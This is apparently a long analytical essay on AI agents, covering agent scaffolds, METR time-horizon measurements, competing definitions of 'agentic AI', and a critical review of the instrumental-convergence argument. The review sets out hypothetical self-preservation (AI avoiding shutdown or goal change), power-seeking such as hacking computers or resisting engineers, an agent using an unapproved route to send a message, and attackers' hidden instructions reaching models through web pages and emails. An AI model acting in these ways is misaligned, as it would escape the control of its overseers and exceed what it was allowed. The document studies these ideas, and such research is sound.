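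An investigator could distinguish between the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the program books the cheapest flight after the note is removed, the note was the cause. If it still prefers a more expensive flight with new instructions, an empty memory and a different scaffold, the model's training is the more likely cause.

The stopping rule can make a system persistent even when the model is not. For example, a coding scaffold might call the model again whenever a test fails, however often the model replies that it has finished. The system looks determined from outside because it keeps trying repairs until the tests pass, but the persistence comes from a line of code that a programmer could delete.

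These goals may still belong to the AI, because a typed request can direct a run much as the sand-counting goal directs Bostrom's machine. The request's effect depends on training, since a model with no tendency to follow instructions would treat "book a flight" as a sentence to continue. A model with that tendency can also follow the wrong text, such as an attacker's hidden instructions, because web pages and emails reach it through the same channel as the user's request.

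### What the products of 2026 add

The leap-year repair takes a few minutes, and the developer watches all of it. Many newer products run for much longer. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* cites Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and had built a whole messaging app that way. Nobody can approve every edit in a run of that length, so the operator has to decide beforehand which actions the agent may take without review and which should make the scaffold pause for a person's approval.

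Long runs also produce more text than a model can take in at once, so developers have the scaffold summarise or discard older material, or store it elsewhere and retrieve the parts that seem relevant. Willison thinks the most promising form of long-term memory is another set of tools, which the model uses to save notes and look them up. Persistent memory lets an agent resume a project on Monday where it left off on Friday, but it also lets an instruction persist after the request that produced it has ended.

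A scheduled wake-up is technically simple. A timer starts the loop at a set hour, perhaps with the instruction to check an inbox and deal with anything urgent. Payroll programs in the 1990s started on a set day of the month in the same way. The agent's actions are less predictable than a payroll program's because they depend on what is in the inbox, and the user may have written the instruction weeks earlier.

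Developers also combine agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company where a human-resources agent processes a new employee, coordinating with an IT agent that sets up accounts and a finance agent that arranges pay. The group can fail even if each agent works correctly alone, for instance if one passes on a mistake and the others build on it. By 2026, Reid and colleagues were also analysing exchanges between different organisations' agents, which no single organisation's controls fully cover.

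In a group of agents, one model's output can be another model's request. If a finance agent pays the wrong salary on an instruction from a human-resources agent, its immediate goal came from a program. The human-resources agent's goal may have come from a manager's request, or it may be a misunderstanding that no person endorsed.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how much agents can do is METR's *time horizon*. METR gives an agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a human expert. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*. The curve has this form:

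$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The number *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026, the 50% horizon was about 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models came out two months apart, so the 50% horizon appears to have doubled in that time. But their 80% horizons were almost the same, at about 66 and 70 minutes, so someone who needs work to be right most of the time would have gained little from the newer model.

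The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model fails to find its upper limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. In May 2026, METR added an early version of a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

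Even well-measured horizons depend on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% when it moved to a larger set of tasks, and cut its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

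METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent works alone for two hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent may also work for longer than its horizon. Anthropic had said that Claude could keep working for 30 hours, while Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. METR also warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do anything a professional does in two hours. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

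Agents do worse on less tidy work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. OpenAI was assessing its own products, and its estimates aren't directly comparable with METR's. Still, they suggest that an agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks can have a much shorter one in a company's everyday work.

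METR has since broadened its tests. Its November update included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its full title.

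None of these figures measures what an agent would pursue if left to itself. METR chooses the task, supplies the scaffold and sets the limit at which the run ends. A long horizon shows that an agent can stay on task through many steps and recover from setbacks, which a goal-directed agent would need to do. But two agents that each complete 12-hour tasks half the time have the same time horizon, even if one stops when its user cancels the job and the other looks for a way to continue.

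## How vendors, buyers and governments define "agentic AI"

Most buyers see the word "agentic" on a web page without seeing the loop inside the product or measuring how long a task it can finish. The word's meaning depends on who published the page. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared leading firms' definitions on seven features, including planning, memory, learning and the use of a language model. Autonomy was the only feature the firms agreed on, and they disagreed about what counted as autonomy.

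IBM and Amazon's cloud division both count simple programs that follow strict rules as agents, much like the reflex agents in Russell and Norvig's textbook. Even so, IBM excludes chatbots, as does OpenAI. The consultancy McKinsey seems to include them, since it suggests that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has already used a rudimentary agent.

### Five current definitions

In a March letter to the US government, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) defined agents as AI systems that determine what actions to take and then take them, using external tools and services "to accomplish goals on behalf of a user".

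The letter replied to a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. NIST describes an agent system largely by its parts: at least one generative AI model, and scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". Such a system can plan and can take autonomous actions that affect the world outside it.

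Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists multi-step planning, some independence and a user-defined goal among an agent's usual features in its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), though it concedes that there is no consensus on what an agent is. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA updated the framework in May, adding case studies on matters such as multi-agent systems and third-party agents.

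The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes agentic AI as a language model, or another general-purpose model, connected to tools such as databases, memory and operating systems. Its report covers only systems that can autonomously pursue goals, adapt to new situations and show some capacity resembling reasoning.

The OECD post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI". An AI agent perceives and acts with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. The post summarises an expert group's report and does not necessarily give the official view of the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy.

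| Definition | Goals | Autonomy | Tools | Planning | Acting for a principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Implied: the system determines its own actions | Yes | No | Yes, a user |
| NIST | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IMDA | Yes, set by the user | Yes, to some degree | Only in its list of an agent's parts | Yes | Only in its summary |
| ICO | Only in the scope of its report | Only in the scope of its report | Yes | Likely, not required | No |
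| OECD, "AI agent" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | Yes | Yes | Only through its agents | Yes, as breaking down tasks | No |

NIST's definition doesn't mention goals, but the same notice lists models that "pursue misaligned objectives" among the security risks. NIST identifies an agent by how it is built and treats what it pursues as something to investigate. That seems the right order, because an engineer can tell from the code whether a model has tools, but not what it tends to pursue.

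The goals mentioned in the other definitions are mostly tasks that someone assigns to the system. The OECD and the ICO come closer to describing a goal-directed agent when they add that the system adapts to new contexts, as the fox does when it leaves the door and tries the wire. Neither specifies whether the system favours the outcome or only follows its instructions to the end.

Anthropic uses both meanings in its letter. It begins with the user's goals, but later contrasts agents with traditional software, which "does not pursue objectives", and warns about a system that "simply pursues the wrong goal". Its examples are milder than this warning. An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation, and another without access to the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters. Anthropic describes both agents as pursuing the user's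 stated goal by a route the user never meant to allow.

The definitions also conflict on ordinary cases. The coding agent that repaired the leap-year function is one model in a loop, so by the OECD post's definitions it is an AI agent but not agentic AI. NIST uses both terms for the same systems. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) criticises the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, for restricting the term in a similar way. It argues that a system's capacity for harm depends on its loop and its permissions, such as the power to change a live database, and not on how many models it contains, which is surely right for anyone trying to manage risk.

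### Agent washing

Some vendors put the label on old products that fit none of these five definitions, a practice called "agent washing". The ICO has seen people use "AI agents" for chatbots that aren't connected to outside tools. In June 2025 the technology consultancy Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were "real", which is at most about 6.5% if "thousands" means at least 2,000.

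The estimate is hard to check. In its announcement, Gartner doesn't list the 130 vendors, say how many it examined or explain how it judged which were genuine, though it refers clients to a fuller report. It describes a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll was about their organisations' investments, not about which vendors were genuine. A Cyprus Mail news report repeated the number without adding a method. The figure is therefore Gartner's own judgement, and Gartner, which sells advice on technology, has some interest in buyers finding the choice difficult.

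It is also unclear what "real" means. A product might be a real agent because a language model chooses its steps, or because the model chooses them well enough to make the product worth buying. Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst quoted in the announcement, said current models lacked the "maturity and agency" to achieve complex business goals on their own. That is a criticism of quality, and a product could fall short on quality while still being an agent in the first sense. Gartner's figure is also more than a year old. Models have improved a good deal since then, and a vendor that was selling a renamed chatbot in June 2025 could easily have added a loop and some tools by now.

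Gartner's advice to buyers, which doesn't depend on the count, is to use agents for jobs that need decisions, automation for routine workflows, and assistants for simple retrieval.

### What a vague label costs

CSIS points out that vendors can sell basic automation as transformational by calling it an "agent", and can avoid scrutiny of a powerful tool-using system by calling it an "assistant".

Suppose a hospital invites bids for an "AI agent" to rearrange cancelled appointments. One firm offers a script that moves each patient to the next free slot. Another offers a language model that can edit the booking system and email patients. Both firms can claim to meet the requirement, and the hospital will struggle to compare their prices or write one test for both. Staff could check the script against its rule on a few hundred old cancellations. For the model, they would also need to know what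 it does when a patient's email contains instructions, or when the only way to free a slot is to move another patient.

CSIS focuses mainly on armed forces. It argues that a defence ministry that asks for "agentic capabilities" without specifying what the system must do may receive little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than anyone realised. Its reviewers may then be unsure whether the system is a decision-support tool or an autonomous platform, and so which safety and legal reviews apply. CSIS relies on hypothetical cases rather than purchases that went wrong, so it is unclear how often the problem arises.

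As a remedy, CSIS proposes that each vendor provide a capability sheet. Buyers and testers would use it to establish what role the system plays in an organisation's decisions, what it can start without approval, and who is responsible when it acts. Highly autonomous systems that touch critical infrastructure would need demanding scenario tests and simulated attacks, while low-autonomy advisory tools would need less testing. The hospital could then use the sheets to distinguish between its two bids without deciding which was an agent.

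An accurate sheet could still be misleading. The agent in Anthropic's calendar example could send messages even though it had no access to email, so a list of its permissions would not have warned the hospital about this.

### Whether the law uses the word

The EU's AI Act does not define agentic AI. As Osmond and Jego explain, it covers agents under its general definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers how to produce outputs that influence its surroundings. A firm's duties depend on the system's intended purpose and on whether the firm develops the system (the provider) or uses it (the deployer).

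Osmond and Jego think it is a mistake to talk about levels of autonomy, because a developer turns a chatbot into an agent by adding a loop and tools, which is a change in structure, not degree. The loop does separate agents from chatbots, but systems that have one also vary in autonomy. IMDA describes arrangements ranging from a person approving every step to people only auditing the results afterwards, and the same loop could run under any of them.

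A stronger objection from Osmond and Jego is that the Act gives no clear way to divide liability when one firm releases a model and a deployer at another firm puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The deployer has then created most of what makes the system an agent. Adding a definition of "agent" to the Act would not by itself solve the liability problem.

Osmond and Jego report that no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI exists in major treaties, statutes or regulations. They use a 2020 framework for Singapore and a 2023 framework for NIST, so they miss the definitions that both published in January 2026, though neither of those texts is law. They also survey no American state laws, so their finding is weak evidence about the states.

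At the federal level, NIST uses "agent" throughout its notice, which only asks the public for information. The notice sets its scope by capability, covering systems that can cause persistent changes outside themselves and generally excluding chatbots and retrieval systems not set up to act autonomously. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which followed in February, aims at voluntary guidelines.

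Renaming a product has little effect where rules depend on what it can do. If the hospital's second bidder renames its agent a "scheduling assistant", the product can still edit bookings, so it still falls within NIST's scope and remains an AI system under the EU Act. A chatbot without tools stays outside NIST's scope even if its maker calls it an agent. In the UK, the ICO found that how data protection law applies depends on a system's design, including the data and tools it can access. Organisations remain responsible for compliance whatever they call the product.

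The label matters much more when it appears in a rule or contract. If a hospital's policy requires a security review for "all AI agents", a vendor might avoid the review by no longer calling its product an agent. Another vendor might start calling its product agentic to win a contract that requires "agentic capabilities".

### The case for a loose label

Buyers still need a word that covers coding agents, browsing agents and assistants that book travel. Anthropic told NIST that the lack of a settled definition is in some ways "a healthy sign", because developers are still experimenting with very different designs. It also warned that overly prescriptive policies could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial reason to prefer flexible rules, but the OECD post illustrates the danger. Rules for "agentic AI" in that post's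 sense, a group of coordinated agents, would not cover a single coding agent that can work for hours.

People can also define a loose term precisely for a particular purpose. ICO and IMDA both acknowledge that definitions vary, then define the term for their own documents. The hospital could do the same by writing in its contract that "agent" means any software in which a language model can change a booking or contact a patient without a member of staff approving it. That definition would cover the second bid, whatever its maker calls it, but not the script.

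Local definitions cause trouble when people copy wording from one document into another. A government might draft a rule on "agentic AI" using NIST's meaning, which covers a single coding agent. If a second government adopts the same wording but uses the OECD post's meaning, its rule would not cover that agent.

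## What the instrumental-convergence argument requires of an agent

The argument that AI agents would seek power depends on how a system chooses what to do. That is harder to put in a contract than what a program can change, which a hospital can use to define "agent." The argument's conditions are demanding, and short versions of it tend to leave most of them out.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

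The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in 2012. It rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means would help an agent achieve many different final goals (outcomes it favours for their own sake). The argument does not require the agent to value power for itself or to dislike people.

Besides survival and resources, Bostrom's list of useful means includes better technology and better reasoning, which would make the agent more effective. It also includes keeping the agent's present goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains this with the stock example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If somebody changed its goal to making as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent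 the change.

Items on the list can conflict, such as preserving one's goals and becoming more intelligent. Bales and colleagues report an argument by Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor.

Tarsney identifies two further premises that the argument needs to get from a tendency to seek power to a catastrophe. The first is that developers would find it hard to be confident, before releasing an agent, that they had trained the tendency out. The second is that a superhuman agent that valued power would endanger humanity. The first premise rests partly on Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a high level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent system would be benevolent.

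### What kind of system the argument is about

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, restricts the argument to systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means making plans and carrying them out, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
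- Strategic awareness means that those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans.

Most systems that fit the broad definitions of "agent" do not have all three. A thermostat does not plan. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, does plan, but its model of the world covers only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't necessarily a planner, since it may not be choosing its words to promote any objective. A product agent that writes a plan and then acts on it comes closer. Carlsmith's standard is whether a system is close enough to a planner that we can predict its behaviour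 by treating it as one.

He deliberately does not require the system to be a utility maximiser, hold an explicit formula for its objective, or plan all the time, though people associate these things with the argument. The system can also consist of many smaller parts, none of which plans. So describing a product as "only" a language model, a loop and some tools is not an objection.

Carlsmith then states instrumental convergence as the claim that if a strategically aware planner pursues objectives its designers did not intend, we should expect by default that it will seek power in unintended ways in at least some situations. He contrasts this with a milder failure, in which an AI running an electricity grid has a flaw in its objectives and, during certain storms, sends electricity to town A and none to town B. That is harmful, but the AI is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if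 it hacked into other computers to work out how to supply town A better, or resisted when engineers tried to take control of the grid away from it.

As early evidence, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps, though they got no reward for touching them. He thinks it is unclear how much planning was involved. The experiment shows that training can produce resource-gathering that nobody directly rewarded, but in a game where winning depended on a few objects.

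Carlsmith's full argument has six premises, and the catastrophe it describes follows only if all of them are true. In 2021 he subjectively estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose 2020 analysis Carlsmith considers the closest to his own, divides goal-directed agency more finely, into six traits. An agent with all six understands that it is part of the world and affects it (self-awareness). It considers many possible courses of action, including long ones (planning), and chooses between them by the value of their results (consequentialism). Distant and long-term effects influence its choices (scale). Its parts work together on the plan it has chosen (coherence), and it revises the plan when circumstances change (flexibility). A calculator probably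 has none of these traits. A satellite navigation system has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams.

Ngo thinks instrumental convergence leads to danger only if an agent's final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power and the agent would pursue power even when the results were extreme. The content of the goals also matters, because an AI with all six traits and the goal of remaining subordinate to people might never try to gain influence.

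### From useful to catastrophic

According to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, people who defend instrumental convergence tend to run together three claims:

1. Some things would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

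Bostrom infers the second claim from the first in his own definition. Thorstad objects with an example about himself. Money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The first claim is about goals taken one at a time, while the second is about whole agents, which usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one.

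The third claim requires still more of an agent, because it is about how much power the agent would pursue and what it would sacrifice to get it. Most people want money, and Thorstad gives his own monthly salary as an example. Far fewer would rob a bank, and very few try to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people would expect to fail, and partly because they find the prospect unappealing. "Power-seeking" can describe both wanting a salary and trying to rule the world, so its meaning can shift within an argument, much as the meaning of "agent" does.

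Defenders often support the third claim by arguing that developers will probably make AI systems with flawed goals. Thorstad agrees that some flaws are likely, but a flaw could be as minor as valuing people drinking green tea slightly too highly. The third claim requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. He doubts that the known examples of flawed goals are this severe. In one, developers rewarded a program for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad notes that many such examples involve very simple systems.

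He also tried a harder case on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer without acting on it. Still, the reply does count against the older picture of an AI that takes an instruction literally because it cannot understand what people meant.

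Carlsmith has since moved some way in Thorstad's direction. In a 2025 essay he writes that people, himself included, often leave instrumental convergence too "amorphous". He now thinks the argument must show that an AI's options and motivations favour seeking power overall, not just that the AI has *some* incentive to seek it. His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of success, and if she succeeds she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, dislikes lying and stealing, and fears getting caught, and on how happy she is in her job.

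A rough inequality can combine these factors. She has reason to steal if

$$p\,(A - I) - (1 - p)\,F > S$$

where *p* is her chance of success, *A* the value to her of the pay-out, *I* her inhibition about what she must do to get it, *F* how bad failure would be, and *S* the value of carrying on as normal. Suppose that *A* is 100, *I* is 30, *F* is 60 and *S* is 20. With an even chance of success, the left side is 5, so she stays honest. If she were certain to succeed it would be 70, and she would steal. If she were certain to succeed but had much stronger scruples, with *I* at 90, the left side would be 10 and she would stay honest again. Thorstad's imaginary bank robbery is like this last case.

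The inequality also shows why earlier writers could say so little about incentives. As Carlsmith explains, they mostly had in mind a superintelligent AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. For such a system, *p* is close to 1, so the possibility of failure hardly matters. *I* is small because the system could choose a route that avoided most of its inhibitions. The inequality then reduces to *A* > *S*, and even a slight preference for having taken over would be enough. Carlsmith thinks the argument is considerably harder to make for an AI without such an overwhelming advantage.

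Even with that advantage, it matters what the agent objects to. An AI that is unwilling to lie might find a way of taking over without lying. But if an AI objects to people losing control of their future, its objection applies to every successful takeover, because they all have that result, and so it lowers *A* itself.

### The seven required properties

The argument gives us reason to expect dangerous power-seeking from a system only if the system has the following *required properties*. The list is compiled from Carlsmith, Ngo and Thorstad, none of whom gives it in this form.

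1. The system has preferences over outcomes in the world. Carlsmith and Ngo both call this consequentialism. Carlsmith requires only that the system care about some outcomes at least a little.
2. Its goals are large or long enough for extra resources to matter. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Hacking into more computers might help in principle, but there would be no time to do it and then use them. Ngo's term for this is scale.
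3. Its preferences are stable across contexts. A plan to gain power achieves nothing if the system drops it halfway for some other priority, which is why Carlsmith requires coherent execution and Ngo lists coherence. The preferences need not last for ever, only for as long as the plan takes.
4. It searches for means that nobody requested. Carlsmith requires that the plans it considers include some that involve seizing power, and Ngo's planning and flexibility cover similar ground. The agent in Anthropic's letter that had no access to email, and passed on a message by editing a calendar invitation, did this on a very small scale.
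5. It has a model of its own situation. This is Carlsmith's strategic awareness and Ngo's self-awareness. The system represents the fact that people can switch it off or retrain it, and what it could do about that.
6. Its competing constraints are weak. Thorstad supplies this condition with his scruples about robbing banks, and Carlsmith with inhibition, fear of failure and satisfaction with the ordinary alternative.
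7. It has capability with opportunity. Carlsmith's advanced capability provides the first half. The second half depends on what the system can reach, because a brilliant hacker on a computer with no network connection cannot do much hacking.

Most of these requirements are matters of degree. A goal can extend over ten minutes, a year or a century, and a system can understand its situation vaguely or in detail. Stability, capability, breadth of search and the strength of constraints also vary. Having preferences over outcomes is closest to a yes-or-no condition, since a slight preference is enough. Opportunity can also be all-or-nothing for a particular action; for example, a program either has the password to a bank account or does not.

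A high degree of one property can make up for a low degree of another. A system with strong scruples might still seek power if success were certain and the prize large enough. But all seven properties must be present to some degree. A system with no model of its own situation could not work out that power would help it, even if it were extremely capable.

The first six properties mostly concern the system itself, though instructions and memory can affect them. Opportunity depends much more on where the system is deployed. The same language model could have plenty of opportunity in one product and almost none in another whose scaffold grants it fewer tools.

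A system that lacks some of these properties can still end up with dangerous amounts of power. Ngo points out that an AI might favour power for its own sake, or that people might hand power over to it. Instrumental convergence explains neither case. In the first, training would have produced the desire for power directly, and the AI would not need to reason that power was useful.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

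Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They counted how many of the possible goals would favour each choice, without trying to predict what goals an AI would have.

Suppose a machine can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle permanently in any one of three states, A, B and C. If we assign rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four end states at random, with all 24 arrangements equally likely, the highest reward falls on "off" in 6 arrangements and on A, B or C in the other 18. So staying on is best in three cases out of four, if we ignore the time it takes to reach each state.

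Staying on is usually best here only because it leads to more end states, not because being on is valuable in itself. If it led to 99 end states, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. In Thorstad's presentation the formula is

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

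*R* gives the reward of each state, and *V\** is the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for the current state, because power concerns what the agent can bring about next. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

In the example, a machine that is off has a power of 1.5, the average of the four rewards. A machine that is on and can still choose between A, B and C gets a reward of 3 in 18 of the 24 arrangements and 2 in the other 6, so its power is 2.75.

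In the general theorems, if the possible futures from one position include a copy of all the futures from another, perhaps with the states relabelled, the first position has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. If the two sets of futures are also closed off from the agent's other choices, moving to the first position tends to be optimal. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so avoiding it is better under most reward functions.

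The results rest on strong assumptions, above all that the agent follows an *optimal* policy, meaning it always takes the best available action. As Russell and Subramanian stressed, no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments, so the theorems do not directly describe any AI that a company could train. Some later work, such as Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár's 2023 paper on trained agents, builds on the same model. The model also has a finite number of states, and the agent's goal must be a discounted sum of rewards for the states it visits. Tarsney points out that many goals do not have this form. Finally, the word "most" gives equal weight to every shuffling of the rewards, which does not reflect how developers choose an AI's goals.

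Thorstad's first of three objections is that the theorems support the wrong conclusion. They concern avoiding shutdown, and at most they suggest that an AI already intent on disempowering people would resist being turned off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they present this as an extrapolation from their results. In their sense of "seeking power", an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to save them.

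His second objection is that the danger would be easy to remove. He replaces the single "off" state with a network of harmless states called Dreamland, which the machine can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three ways of staying awake, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. By the same counting argument, the machine would now do best in Dreamland under most goals. A defender who accepts this must also accept that engineers could make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. A defender could instead reply that any sensible agent would regard nine ways of counting sheep as much the same. That seems right, but then we can infer little about what an agent would choose from the number of states, which the original argument about shutdown relied on.

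Thorstad's third objection is that Turner and colleagues' model leaves out training, which shapes the goals an AI ends up with. He compares training to his own upbringing. Faced with an old lady who needs to cross the road, he would much rather help her than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values he places on these four outcomes, he would prefer one of the crimes in three cases out of four. This does not mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not shuffle his values. Adding more possible crimes to the list would not have made him more likely to commit one either. An AI's training also favours some goals over others.

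This last objection seems the most serious. The theorems describe what we should expect if we knew nothing about where an agent's goals came from, but we usually know something. That knowledge could lower our estimate of the danger if training reliably instils decent values, or raise it if training rewards gathering resources.

### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney tries to keep what is true in the thesis without relying on the assumption about discounted rewards. He imagines an agent that always maximises expected utility but whose ranking of outcomes is random, with no outcome more likely than any other to rank highly. He measures the agent's power by the range of outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, that it can bring about.

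If one option offers everything another does and something extra, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, adding many possibilities and removing few, because a living agent can generally sit still and get whatever would have happened if it had died. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it.

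But few real choices are like this, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. To illustrate the proof, suppose a restaurant has four dishes and will serve you one at random. You may either veto one dish, which leaves a one-third chance of each of the others, or promote one dish, which raises its chance to one half and leaves the others at one sixth each.

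A diner who likes everything except the liver should use the veto, because it guarantees her a dish she likes, while promoting a favourite would leave a one-in-six chance of liver. A diner who likes only the risotto should promote it, because that gives her a one-half chance of getting it, compared with one third if she vetoes another dish. Neither option simply gives more power than the other, so to predict which one diners will choose, we need to know whether they tend to be easy or hard to please.

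The difficulty mostly disappears when the power available is nearly absolute. A diner who could order any dish with near certainty would have no use for a veto or a promotion. Similarly, Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power would tempt most utility maximisers, unless they already had very good prospects or seeking it had very serious downsides. If future AI agents have a real chance of such power, instrumental convergence is very useful for predicting what they will do. It may be of little use if they live in a world more like ours, where even the most powerful have rivals and lose other things by pursuing power. The factors Carlsmith lists for the employee support much the same conclusion, because her chance of success matters so much. This makes capability with opportunity a particularly important property.

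Tarsney adds that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical about how much follows from the thesis. Gallow finds that some goals are convergent but, as Tarsney reports, does not think power-seeking is one of them. Agents with random desires may be biased towards keeping their options open, but Thorstad explains that, for Gallow, disempowering humanity could close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This bias is also weaker than a drive to make options as secure as possible, which is what would lead an AI to remove every threat. Gallow also warns against defining power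 as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice, because power would then be useful by definition and the thesis would be uninteresting.

Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results also assume random desires, so the assumption limits both sides. If real AI systems have goals of some particular kind, they might be much less inclined to seek power than a random agent, or much more. Tarsney claims only that the thesis contains a "grain of truth", and he doesn't say how strong the tendency is except in the case where power expands in every direction, so "more likely than not" could mean 51%.

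### Replies from defenders of the argument

Defenders do not need the tendency to seek power to be universal. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would be inclined to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. His theorems do not establish that figure, but he is right that a risk can be serious without being likely. Thorstad's third claim, that a *wide range* of agents would pursue catastrophic amounts of power, is also stronger in one respect than the argument requires. Carlsmith needs only some of the systems in use to pursue that much power, and a few could do immense harm, as a few of the people who tried to rule the world have done.

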